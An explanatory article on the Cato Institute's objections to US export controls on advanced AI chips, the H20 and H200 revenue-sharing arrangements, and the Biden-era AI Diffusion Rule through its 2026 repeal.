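# The Cato Institute's criticism of US AI chip export controls and the Diffusion Rule

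## What do US chip export controls restrict, and who at Cato has criticised them?

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government license before they sell China the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips or the machines that make them. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argue that these export controls are too broad, cost American firms sales and push China to build its own chips. Their main opponents are the China hawks, who put limiting China's power ahead of trade with it and want strict technology controls. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2, 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds write that the United States could bargain with Beijing over the controls or enforce them seriously, but they think a middle path is more likely.

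### Why chips matter, and how a license works

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. This takes far too much arithmetic for ordinary processors, so AI companies link thousands of specialized chips in data centers. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design these chips, each of which does thousands of calculations at once. AI companies also need the chips to run the finished model for users. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a China hawk, argued in testimony in June 2026 that the most advanced AI increasingly benefits from scale, so a country short of good chips trains smaller models and runs fewer experiments.

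Advanced chips are also dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. A 2023 note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *The United States Announces Export Controls*, lists nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and missile defenses among the things chips help engineers develop. According to the note, making a chip can take two months and thousands of steps, a single production machine can cost more than $100 million, and only a handful of firms in the world can design, equip or run a factory for the best chips. Because there are so few suppliers, a government that controls one of the steps has leverage over the rest.

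US export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. An exporter first checks its product against a BIS list, which describes goods by technical measures such as processing speed. It then considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use, since a chip that ships freely to Japan may need a license for China. If the product needs a license, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments, including Defense and State, and approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it. The decision depends largely on the policy BIS has announced for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve, and most companies treat that as a ban.

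BIS draws its authority over chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The statute lets the executive branch control dual-use exports on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and restrict certain kinds of work by Americans abroad. It also contains a policy statement, which Cato's scholars often cite, that export controls "should be fully coordinated with the multilateral export control regimes", the groups of supplier countries that agree on common lists. A Cato Institute post of October 2022 quotes the line to criticise the Biden administration, which had just acted without its allies. But the statement is only guidance, and it did not stop BIS from imposing a unilateral control, one without matching rules in other supplier countries.

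Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories. They send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of their chips in Taiwan, so a chip can reach a Chinese customer without ever entering the United States. The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers such chips by extending US controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology. Every high-end chip in the world is connected to US technology through design software or factory equipment. TSMC therefore needs a US license to send a controlled chip to China, even if a Chinese firm designed the chip and hired TSMC to make it. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, traces this use of the rule to the earlier American campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

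### The controls of October 2022

The US government first signalled the new policy at the end of August 2022, when it notified Nvidia and AMD of limits on selling their best graphics processors to China. The full rules followed on October 7. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls them a landmark in US-China relations.

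BIS required a license to export a chip to China if the chip exceeded a given processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-transfer test mattered because training a large model means splitting the work among many chips, which must constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's leading data-center chips met both tests.

The rules on chipmaking equipment aimed to limit China's ability to make its own replacements for chips it could no longer buy. According to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, BIS applied a presumption of denial to equipment for making logic chips, which perform calculations, at the 14- or 16-nanometer generation or newer (smaller numbers mean newer generations). It set similar limits for the two main kinds of memory chip. Some foreign manufacturers with plants in China, including TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and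 SK Hynix, obtained one-year licenses to carry on.

BIS also barred any "US person", which includes citizens and permanent residents, from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even with tools that the controls did not cover. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon), reportedly responded immediately by telling its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. According to CSIS, at least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip firms held US citizenship and had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship.

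BIS justified the package by saying that the Chinese military could use the computing power to plan and decide faster, run autonomous weapons, and simulate new weapons, including nuclear ones. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

According to the October 2022 Cato Institute post, Washington had previously barred sales to the Chinese military but permitted commercial ones. The new rules made little distinction between customers. The post quotes Gregory Allen of CSIS, who pointed out that even an American company with a data center in China could no longer receive the best AI chips there. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had used a "sliding scale", content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". CSIS's *Export Control* reports that Sullivan acknowledged the older approach went back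 at least 25 years.

Both descriptions are fair, though the 2022 controls departed less sharply from earlier policy than the Cato post suggests. Before 2022, Washington had already used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cut off Huawei, which had a huge civilian business, from chips made abroad. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could not buy ASML's best machines. In 2022 BIS expanded the controls from particular companies and machines to every buyer in China, and covered chips, equipment and expertise together.

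The administration stopped distinguishing between customers because of China's doctrine of Military-Civil Fusion, under which civilian technology companies are supposed to support the armed forces. If the army can use a chip in a commercial data center whenever it wants, a rule against military sales achieves little. The Cato post says this might justify the change but argues that the scope is too broad, at least on the evidence the government had made public.

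### From the 2023 update to the H20

Nvidia responded to the 2022 threshold by building two chips that fell just under it and so needed no license. The A800 and H800 kept nearly all the processing power of the originals but exchanged data more slowly. On October 17, 2023, BIS closed the gap by dropping the data-exchange test and judging chips on their total processing power and how densely they packed it. *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate the U.S. rivalry with China* (Henshall, 2023) describes the update as part of a wider turn away from the hope that trade would make China more democratic. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said on the day of the announcement that the rules were complicated but the administration's goals were clear (CNAS, 2023).

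In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and to more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to its list of restricted buyers. The Diffusion Rule followed a month later and sorted all countries into tiers for access to AI chips. The Biden administration had called its approach a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight control over very few technologies. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls have since grown to cover large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries. Triolo does not write for Cato, but Cato makes a similar criticism.

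Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the 2023 update to the controls, cutting the chip's processing power well below the new limits but keeping its very fast memory, which the limits did not cover. The H20 was therefore poorly suited to training large models but good for running them, because generating text requires repeatedly reading the model's weights from memory. Chipmakers can design to any threshold a regulator publishes, and CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* treats such chips as an entirely predictable result of the controls.

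The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 by imposing a new license requirement on the H20 and chips that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. It cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. The requirement also covered AMD's comparable chip, the MI308. Nvidia, which had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments.

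Three months later, in July, the administration reversed course and announced that it would approve H20 sales, though it did not issue the licenses immediately, according to the Tax Policy Center. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" product and said that Washington wanted Chinese companies to keep relying on American technology. In an August 2025 post, the Cato Institute objected that the government had not explained what had happened to its concern about the supercomputer. The objection is reasonable, since the chip had not changed between April and July. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their China sales in exchange for the licenses.

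### Cato and its authors

Fortune (2025) describes Cato as a libertarian think tank that the billionaire Charles Koch cofounded in 1977. Its scholars favor limited government and free markets. Scott Lincicome, Cato's vice president for general economics, runs the Herbert A. Stiefel Center for Trade Policy Studies, which produces Cato's trade work. According to Cato Institute's *Scott Lincicome*, a staff biography, he spent two decades as an international trade lawyer at White & Case and writes the Capitolism column for The Dispatch. Clark Packard is a research fellow at the center. According to Cato Institute's *Clark Packard*, he previously worked on trade policy at the R Street Institute and the National Taxpayers Union, and was an attorney and adviser to two governors of South Carolina.

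Matt Mittelsteadt was a technology policy research fellow at the Cato Institute when he criticized the Diffusion Rule, and has since left. His Cato profile lists a master's degree in cybersecurity, a job in healthcare IT and a fellowship in AI policy at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University.

Packard's criticism came first, six months before the October 2022 chip controls. *Why We Should Be Wary of Export Controls* (Packard, 2022), published in The Dispatch on April 13, was prompted by the new sanctions on Russia. Packard supported those sanctions because the United States had imposed them together with its allies, but worried about how Washington might use export controls next. The article gave semiconductors as an example of a product for which it is hard to decide whether to restrict exports. Cato's post on the October controls applied much the same tests.

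Lincicome joined the argument in May 2023 as co-author of *Course Correction*, a Cato policy analysis that sets out a full economic policy toward China (Packard and Lincicome 2023). Most of the paper concerns tariffs, trade agreements and immigration, and only about a page covers export controls. That emphasis helps explain why Packard and Lincicome see chip controls as one more case of a government restricting trade in the name of security. Their usual example of how such restrictions go wrong is the first Trump administration's tariffs on steel and aluminum, which fell on close allies.

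Neither author rejects controls outright. *Course Correction* accepts limits on materials used only for nuclear weapons and says that controls can be a useful tool. In Senate testimony in September 2024, Packard listed forced technology transfer and state-directed hacking among China's abuses, and added that free traders since Adam Smith have allowed limited exceptions for national security. They disagree with the hawks about how wide the exception should be. In August 2025, Packard told the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) that the revenue-sharing deal with Nvidia and AMD raised a serious separation of powers problem.

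Mittelsteadt provided the detailed critique of the Diffusion Rule. When news came in May 2025 that the Trump administration planned to rescind it, the Cato Institute published a statement in which he called the rule an "immensely complicated bureaucratic mess" and welcomed the decision. He also asked whether the administration would drop the rule's controls on advanced AI models along with those on chips, a question most of the coverage had not raised.

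## Why do Cato's trade scholars think the controls are too broad and too costly?

Cato's economic case against the controls is that if a Chinese buyer refused a sale by Washington can get a similar product from another country, the American company loses the sale, a less efficient producer gains it, and the buyer ends up with much the same equipment. Packard made this argument in his April 2022 article, and Cato's later writing repeats it.

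### The substitution argument

If Washington bans a sale without persuading other supplier countries to do the same, the buyer turns to a supplier outside the ban. The American company loses revenue, which leaves it less to spend on the research that keeps it ahead. The buyer's government is no weaker, because it still gets the product. Over time the ban may even strengthen the company's competitors. Packard quotes Eric Hirschhorn, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department for most of the Obama administration, warning that tight unilateral controls would probably "drive research and development, and ultimately production, offshore".

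In a hypothetical case, a Chinese cloud company wants to buy 10,000 American chips at $20,000 each, for a total of $200 million. The American seller spends a fifth of its revenue on research, so the order would fund $40 million of research. The US government forbids the sale, and a foreign rival offers a chip that is 80 percent as fast for $18,000. The Chinese company buys 12,500 of these for $225 million and gets the computing power it wanted. The ban has cost the buyer an extra $25 million and the American seller $200 million in sales, and the rival has $225 million in revenue that it can use to improve its chip.

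Now suppose the rival's chip is only a fifth as fast and its factory can make just 5,000 a year. The Chinese company can buy the entire year's output and still have only a tenth of the computing power it wanted. The American seller loses the same $200 million, but this time the ban has limited the buyer's computing power. So the argument depends on whether a close substitute exists and the buyer can get enough of it.

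Packard cites Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who found that less than 3 percent of Russia's imports came from the United States in 2020. An American ban alone would therefore have changed little for Russia, which is why Packard emphasizes acting with allies.

Advanced AI chips were hard for China to replace in 2022, since the Foreign Direct Product Rule stopped Chinese firms from simply hiring TSMC to make equivalents. In an October 2022 post, the Cato Institute argued that if China could "eventually" find the products at home or in third countries, the United States would have denied its own companies sales without making itself safer. Cato did not estimate how long that would take, or what a delay would be worth. Someone who thinks the next five years of AI matter most might accept the lost sales in exchange for a ban that works for only five years.

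The lost revenue also depends on whether the seller has chips to spare. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that when Washington relaxed some of the controls in December 2025, some analysts worried that Nvidia would use manufacturing capacity for China that could have served American customers. If Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, a ban mostly changes who buys them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the loss much higher. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) quotes him telling lawmakers that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year. Huang has an obvious interest in a large figure, and his figure is the size of a market, some of which Chinese chipmakers would have won anyway.

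### Acting without allies

In an October 2022 post, Cato worried that by acting alone, BIS would antagonize the countries Washington needed to put pressure on Beijing. It quoted Ryan Hass, a former China director at the National Security Council, who thought the administration had decided to move first and accept the consequences to show other governments it was serious.

Supporters of the controls defended that decision. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, concluded that despite some flaws, the administration got the scope, scale and above all the timing right. On their account, the alternative to acting alone was to spend more time bringing allies on board, while Chinese companies could have kept buying. But supporters knew that the United States could not act alone for long. In November 2022, CNAS's *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022) called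 on Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls.

The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, which considerably weakens Cato's charge. Packard's argument applied better to machines than to chips because Dutch and Japanese companies were the obvious substitutes for American toolmakers, and the new rules removed much of that alternative supply. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* credits the joint equipment controls with setting China back by years, but it sides with Cato on the chips themselves, arguing that those restrictions only encouraged China to build its own industry.

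Packard could fairly answer that the equipment controls support his rule, since they worked once allies joined. But they also support the administration's decision to act first, if that decision persuaded the allies to join. The Cato Institute's *Course Correction*, by Packard and Lincicome, does not consider that possibility and repeats the general warning against unilateral controls.

### Scope, timing and Taiwan

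In the October 2022 post, Cato argued that the controls were too broad and that "a scalpel is almost always better than a hatchet". Cato accepted that chips matter to national security because weapons depend on them, but it wanted the government to explain, as far as secrecy allowed, how the specific products on the list threatened the United States.

Cato mostly asked questions about the timing of the rules. BIS had announced them while the world economy was faltering and shortly before the Chinese Communist Party's 20th National Congress, which risked embarrassing Beijing. The US midterm elections were a month away, and Congress had just passed the Chips and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories. Cato wondered whether the controls were meant to push more production back to the United States. It offered no evidence that this aim or the elections motivated the controls, and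 it acknowledged that there may have been good classified reasons to act at once.

The worry about Taiwan is more serious, since China claims the island as its territory. Cato argued that by cutting China off from foreign chips and damaging its ability to make its own, Washington could "arguably hasten" an attempt to take Taiwan by force. The controls limit China's access to Taiwanese chips, so China would lose less if a war stopped their production. But Taiwan's factories depend on foreign machines, parts and software, which an invader could not count on getting.

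This objection is in tension with the substitution argument. China would have a new reason to seize Taiwan's factories only if it could not get good chips another way, and the substitution argument assumes it can. Cato could reconcile the two by saying that the controls hurt China badly at first and less as substitutes appear. But then, in the early years, the controls would provide the security benefit that Packard's argument denies, as well as increase the danger to Taiwan.

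Cato also predicted that the controls would further convince China's leaders that they needed to make their own chips. Beijing had already set that goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, so the controls could at most speed up an existing policy.

### The five guardrails of 2023

Packard and Lincicome turned these objections into five tests for any future control. *Course Correction* calls them guardrails and closely follows the list in Packard's 2022 article:

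1. Define national security clearly and tie it to defense and defense-related goods.
2. Weigh the security gain against the economic cost, including sales that American exporters lose and retaliation by foreign governments.
3. Avoid unilateral controls in all but the rarest cases, even when the threat is real and outweighs the cost.
4. Consult the affected companies beforehand, let them appeal quickly to a court, and set a date on which the control expires.
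5. Make the control as narrow as possible.

The first guardrail reflects Packard's general suspicion of security claims in trade policy. *To compete with China, the U.S. should admit more immigrants* (2023), a China Project interview from the same month, summarizes his view of national security fears as the "last refuge of the scoundrel". He is referring to steel and aluminum tariffs, and the charge is much harder to make against controls on chips that can help design missiles.

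As an example of hidden costs, *Course Correction* cites Chinese companies that stockpiled chips because of earlier controls. Their buying worsened the global chip shortage during the pandemic, so the controls also hurt manufacturers that had nothing to do with China's military.

The expiry date would change current practice most. In his 2022 article, Packard proposed an annual review, after which the control would lapse unless the government could show that lifting it would endanger national security. The reason, according to the October 2022 post, is that a chip good enough for a weapons system today may be out of date tomorrow but still useful to ordinary businesses. That holds for many products, but an AI chip can fall behind the newest American ones and still be better than anything China makes. Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, was no longer the company's best by January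 2026, but CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) still judged it a significant step up from what China could get at home. A review based only on whether a chip was still advanced by American standards would overlook its advantage over Chinese chips.

Cato's scholars accept some sanctions and acknowledge that export controls can work. Packard wrote that controls can stall a competitor's progress, as with Huawei's 5G equipment. He wanted Washington to enforce broad sanctions vigorously where they were justified. *Course Correction* accepts sanctions on Chinese firms that hack American companies to steal trade secrets. The October 2022 post ends with a concession that the chip controls might "prove wise" and a call for more caution and a fuller official justification.

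Packard and Lincicome would rather improve America's position than hold China back. They recommend admitting more skilled immigrants, joining the Pacific trade agreement that Trump left in 2017, and letting companies deduct research spending immediately. They oppose the Chips Act subsidies, which they expect to dampen innovation and reward lobbying. Wessner (2026) agrees in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China without securing a lasting American lead, but would keep targeted restrictions and pair them with sustained investment in American innovation.

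### Licenses for 15 percent of revenue

In an August 2025 Cato Institute post, a group of the institute's scholars objected to the unusual offer of H20 licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

The first objection was constitutional. The Export Clause in Article I bars Congress from taxing exports ("No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State"). The president imposed this charge without Congress, which is why Packard was concerned about the separation of powers.

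However, the clause applies to goods exported from a state, and the H20 probably never entered one. TSMC had opened a factory in Arizona but reportedly made other models there, so the H20 likely came from Taiwan. A chip that travels from Taiwan to China still needs a US license, but it can hardly be called an export from an American state. Cato's scholars acknowledged that this weakened the constitutional argument.

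Their argument from ECRA applies wherever the chip is made. The statute bars BIS from charging a fee for "the submission, processing, or consideration of an application" for an export license. Nvidia had to agree to the payment to get the license, although a defender of the deal could argue that a share of later sales is not a fee for considering an application. Cato's scholars could find no other law that authorized the payment.

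Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, came to the same conclusion. Gooding reports in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* that Teter told congressional investigators on December 2, 2026 that Nvidia had refused to pay because no statute or regulation required it to. He cited both ECRA's ban on fees and the Constitution. He said Nvidia had shipped only a few of the chips and "we didn't pay any 15 percent". So Nvidia apparently never paid anything under the arrangement Cato criticized in 2025.

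The post also accused the administration of crony capitalism, in which companies prosper by pleasing the government. It grouped the chip deal with several others from the same summer. Nippon Steel had given the government a "golden share" in US Steel, with a veto over some business decisions, to win approval for its takeover. Apple had promised $600 billion of American investment after Trump threatened a tariff on iPhones. The White House had announced a 100 percent tariff on imported chips but exempted companies building in the United States. Cato complained that the largest companies can afford to buy their way out of such rules, while everyone else has to follow them.

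Finally, Cato argued that the deal undermined the government's case for the controls. Taking 15 percent of the revenue did nothing to reduce the danger if the H20 could help China's military, and there had been no good reason to stop the sales if it could not. People with different views of China made similar points. Gresser (2025), at the Progressive Policy Institute, wrote that officials should base their decisions on security and that the government should not earn money from approving sales. Cameron quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, who said that export controls "aren't bargaining chips".

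The deal also tested the claim that controls cost American companies their Chinese sales. Washington had agreed to lift the restriction, but Chinese officials began questioning Tencent and ByteDance about their H20 purchases, and National Review reports that Beijing cracked down on the chip to protect its own manufacturers. Cato's scholars blamed the earlier controls for pushing China to develop alternatives. Even if they are right, repealing a control does not necessarily bring the customers back.

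### The 25 percent tariff on the H200

The administration's next arrangement had a stronger legal basis. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received a quarter of the revenue. On January 13, 2026, BIS issued a rule that allowed such sales under certain conditions. According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an exporter must certify that it is selling China fewer than half as many chips of a given model as it has sold in the United States.

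Trump imposed the charge the next day, as a 25 percent tariff on imports of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The chips come from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff, and then go on to China. According to Reason (2026), the order exempts chips for almost every American use, including data centers, research, startups and consumer products. The tariff therefore falls only on chips bound for other countries, and CNAS calls it in effect a 25 percent export fee.

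The Constitution allows import duties, and a tariff is not a fee that BIS charges for a license, so the design formally avoids both of Cato's legal objections. But it also brings the chips into the United States, so nobody can argue, as they could about the H20, that the goods were not exported from a US state. If a court judged the charge by its effect rather than its name, the exemptions would be strong evidence that it is a tax on exports.

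Lincicome (2026) responded for Cato in a November 18 column, *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga*. He described the tariff as a way to "skirt" the ban on export taxes, but he objected mainly to the conflict of interest. He wrote that officials who decide whether a sale threatens national security should not also be allowed to collect a commission on it. He added that since June 2025 the government had agreed to take stakes in 41 companies, 27 of them through the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS.

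Huang's testimony two weeks later supports the idea that the two sides bargained over the rate. According to Cameron, Huang said that Trump first proposed 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Huang accepted when Trump settled on 25. Teter recalled the president asking how charges of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent would affect Nvidia's business. Neither account connects the rate to the risk the chips posed.

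The duties have raised a modest amount of money. Lincicome compared the duties paid on the relevant chips with American re-exports of them to China, Hong Kong and Macau, and estimated that the government had collected at most $333 million through September 2026. At a rate of 25 percent, that means at most about $1.3 billion of chips. The Commerce Department has licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent. Since each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, most of them had probably not shipped by then. Lincicome objects to giving the government any financial interest in whether the chips can be sold to China. He does not claim that the money decided federal policy, and such a small sum is unlikely to have done so.

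A fee also works against the economic reason for allowing sales. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, supports the exports in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) because they take money from Chinese competitors and pay for American research, but it opposes the fee for undermining that goal. On the hypothetical $200 million order, a 25 percent fee would take $50 million, more than the $40 million the seller would have spent on research.

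Lincicome wants the government to end both revenue-sharing arrangements, sell its stakes in companies, and limit export controls to "only the most serious items". He does not say whether the H200 is one of them.

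## Why did Cato oppose the Diffusion Rule, and what followed its rescission?

Packard and Lincicome mainly criticized controls on sales to China. The Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced a week before it left office in January 2025, also covered the rest of the world. It included what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls the first export controls on AI model weights. Mittelsteadt's 2025 comment to BIS is mostly about the weights.

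### Three tiers of countries

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that, under the rule, a company needed a license to send an advanced AI chip to a buyer in any country unless an exception applied. The exceptions depended mainly on where the buyer operated and had its headquarters.

The top tier consisted of 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips without a license. According to the regulation's text in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* (2026), they had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the top tier, or let such companies rent them to train the most powerful models. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the bottom tier, which consisted of Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including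 China, Iran and North Korea.

About 150 countries were in the middle tier, including Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates. BIS would normally approve sales to a middle-tier country until it reached its allocation, and refuse them after that. Most countries' allocation through 2027 equaled about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. Small orders needed no license and did not count toward the allocation.

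Large cloud companies could avoid the country caps by applying for a general authorization. Under the limits in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a company from the United States or an allied country could build data centers in most of the world if it kept at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half their chips in the United States. An American company with a million chips could therefore place at most 250,000 in the middle tier, including at most 70,000 in India. Companies from middle-tier countries could apply for a separate authorization, which had its own limit for each country where they built.

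The control on weights covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. It would take 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed nearly ten months to perform that many operations. BIS exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries, while spreading American AI. BIS also wanted to stop buyers from evading the China controls through third countries. The rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks.

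Lennart Heim of RAND and Janet Egan of CNAS, who defended the general approach, were more concerned with chips than with model weights. A country that hosts a very large cluster can train its own advanced models or rent the cluster to someone who will. Heim saw the rule as a way to use the American lead in chips to set security standards abroad while it lasted. China had few advanced chips to export, so middle-tier countries could not easily refuse the American terms and buy elsewhere.

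### Mittelsteadt's case against licensing weights

Mittelsteadt argued that once the government had a license regime for weights, it would keep expanding it. BIS's announcement gave him some support, since it said the controls would "initially" cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS had also widened the chip controls in 2023 and 2024. But the exemption for weaker closed models would narrow the weight controls whenever a developer published a stronger open model, because every closed model below it would automatically become exempt.

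The threshold soon became a poor guide to which models were advanced. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. To cover such models, BIS would have had to lower the threshold or add a test of what a model can do, and either change would have been the kind of expansion Mittelsteadt predicted. As written, though, the rule would have burdened Anthropic less than he feared, because it would have missed most of the company's new models. No reliable count exists of how many models from all developers have passed the threshold. Companies seldom publish how much computation they used in training, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically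 been too high.

Mittelsteadt also described the security requirements as a tax on deployment. Anyone hosting controlled weights abroad would need a guarded data center and a yearly audit, which he priced at up to $367,000. The big cloud companies could easily absorb the expense, but most small operators could not. For a cloud company that has spent $200 million on 10,000 chips at $20,000 each, the audit would add less than 0.2 percent. A hospital that runs a model on a single eight-chip server has spent $160,000 on chips, and the audit could cost more than twice that every year.

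BIS had a reason to impose the rule. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it, and the developer cannot take it back. Weights are easier to steal from a server in a hospital basement than from a guarded data center. Mittelsteadt's cost figures show that the rule would have been expensive for small users, but the expense could still be worthwhile if the model were dangerous enough. However, the number of training operations is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

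He also objected that the rule shut out people who wanted to run a model on their own machines. A bank might want this to keep its data private, and a factory might need a model that works without an internet connection. The rule did not stop either from using an American model over the internet. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they cannot download it. Developers of closed models also rarely give customers their weights. The rule would therefore have blocked few existing arrangements, though it could have kept developers from offering new ones.

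Poland was Mittelsteadt's example of an ally the rule treated badly. It belongs to NATO, but BIS put it in the middle tier, so a Polish company would have needed a license to obtain controlled weights. However, under the eCFR text, American and other top-tier companies could store weights in a middle-tier country if the facility met three of BIS's security guidelines. Microsoft or a German company could therefore have run a controlled model in Warsaw for Polish customers without a license. Poland would have kept access to the models, contrary to what Mittelsteadt's comment implied. But the license requirement for Polish companies would still have been a serious restriction for an army that wants to keep its systems running if a foreign supplier cuts it off.

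Finally, Mittelsteadt expected users who could not get American models to turn to Chinese ones. Cato's trade scholars make the same substitution argument about chips, but it is stronger for models because millions of people can download the same open model, while a chipmaker can sell only what its factories produce. Heim's point that China had few chips to export therefore does not rebut the argument about models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model for anyone to download a week after BIS announced the rule.

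But BIS exempted American open models as well, so a foreign company that wanted to run its own model did not have to choose a Chinese one. BIS never enforced the rule, so its license requirements did not cause Chinese models to gain any users they have gained since 2025, and nobody can measure how many users the rule would have driven away.

### Eighteen months between announcement and repeal

BIS announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation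 to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

The same day, it issued three guidance documents. One warned companies about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. Another described the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. The third advised companies on how to keep their chips from being diverted.

There is no evidence that Cato brought about the rescission. BIS's complaints about bureaucracy and offended allies overlapped with Mittelsteadt's, but its announcement did not mention model weights, his main subject. Many others had also criticized the rule, including Brookings, ITIF and Nvidia. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the official record of the rule, lists 67 public comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rescission came amid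 protests from industry and American allies.

Mittelsteadt had welcomed the reported plan in the Cato Institute statement, but he understood that it would "partially rescind" the rule. He warned that if the controls on weights survived, their security costs and licenses could still hold back American AI companies abroad. His worry was reasonable, because BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the rule, according to the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

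In practice, Kessler's order covered the whole rule, including its controls on model weights, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. This confused exporters. In June 2025, Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce Department official, told a government advisory committee, "Either fix it or don't." According to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), she would have advised companies to follow the rules as published. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in March.

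Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the May 2025 announcement. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision of May 12, 2026, that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule. GAO also found that a blanket promise not to enforce a regulation counts as a new rule, which an agency must submit to Congress before it can take effect. BIS had not done so. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation.

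BIS finally repealed the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal removed the classification for model weights, which settled the question Mittelsteadt had raised a year and a half earlier. BIS kept both an exception for companies that need chips for manufacturing and development and the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the repeal and describes the new rule only as a way to stop people from getting around existing restrictions by remotely using data centers in third countries.

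### Bilateral deals and new licenses

Without the tiers, Washington could bargain with each country separately. Critics of that approach warned that exporters might face a different set of rules for each of 195 countries. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argued for keeping tiers. A tier system is crude, but it gives similar countries the same terms and lets companies know the terms before they plan a data center.

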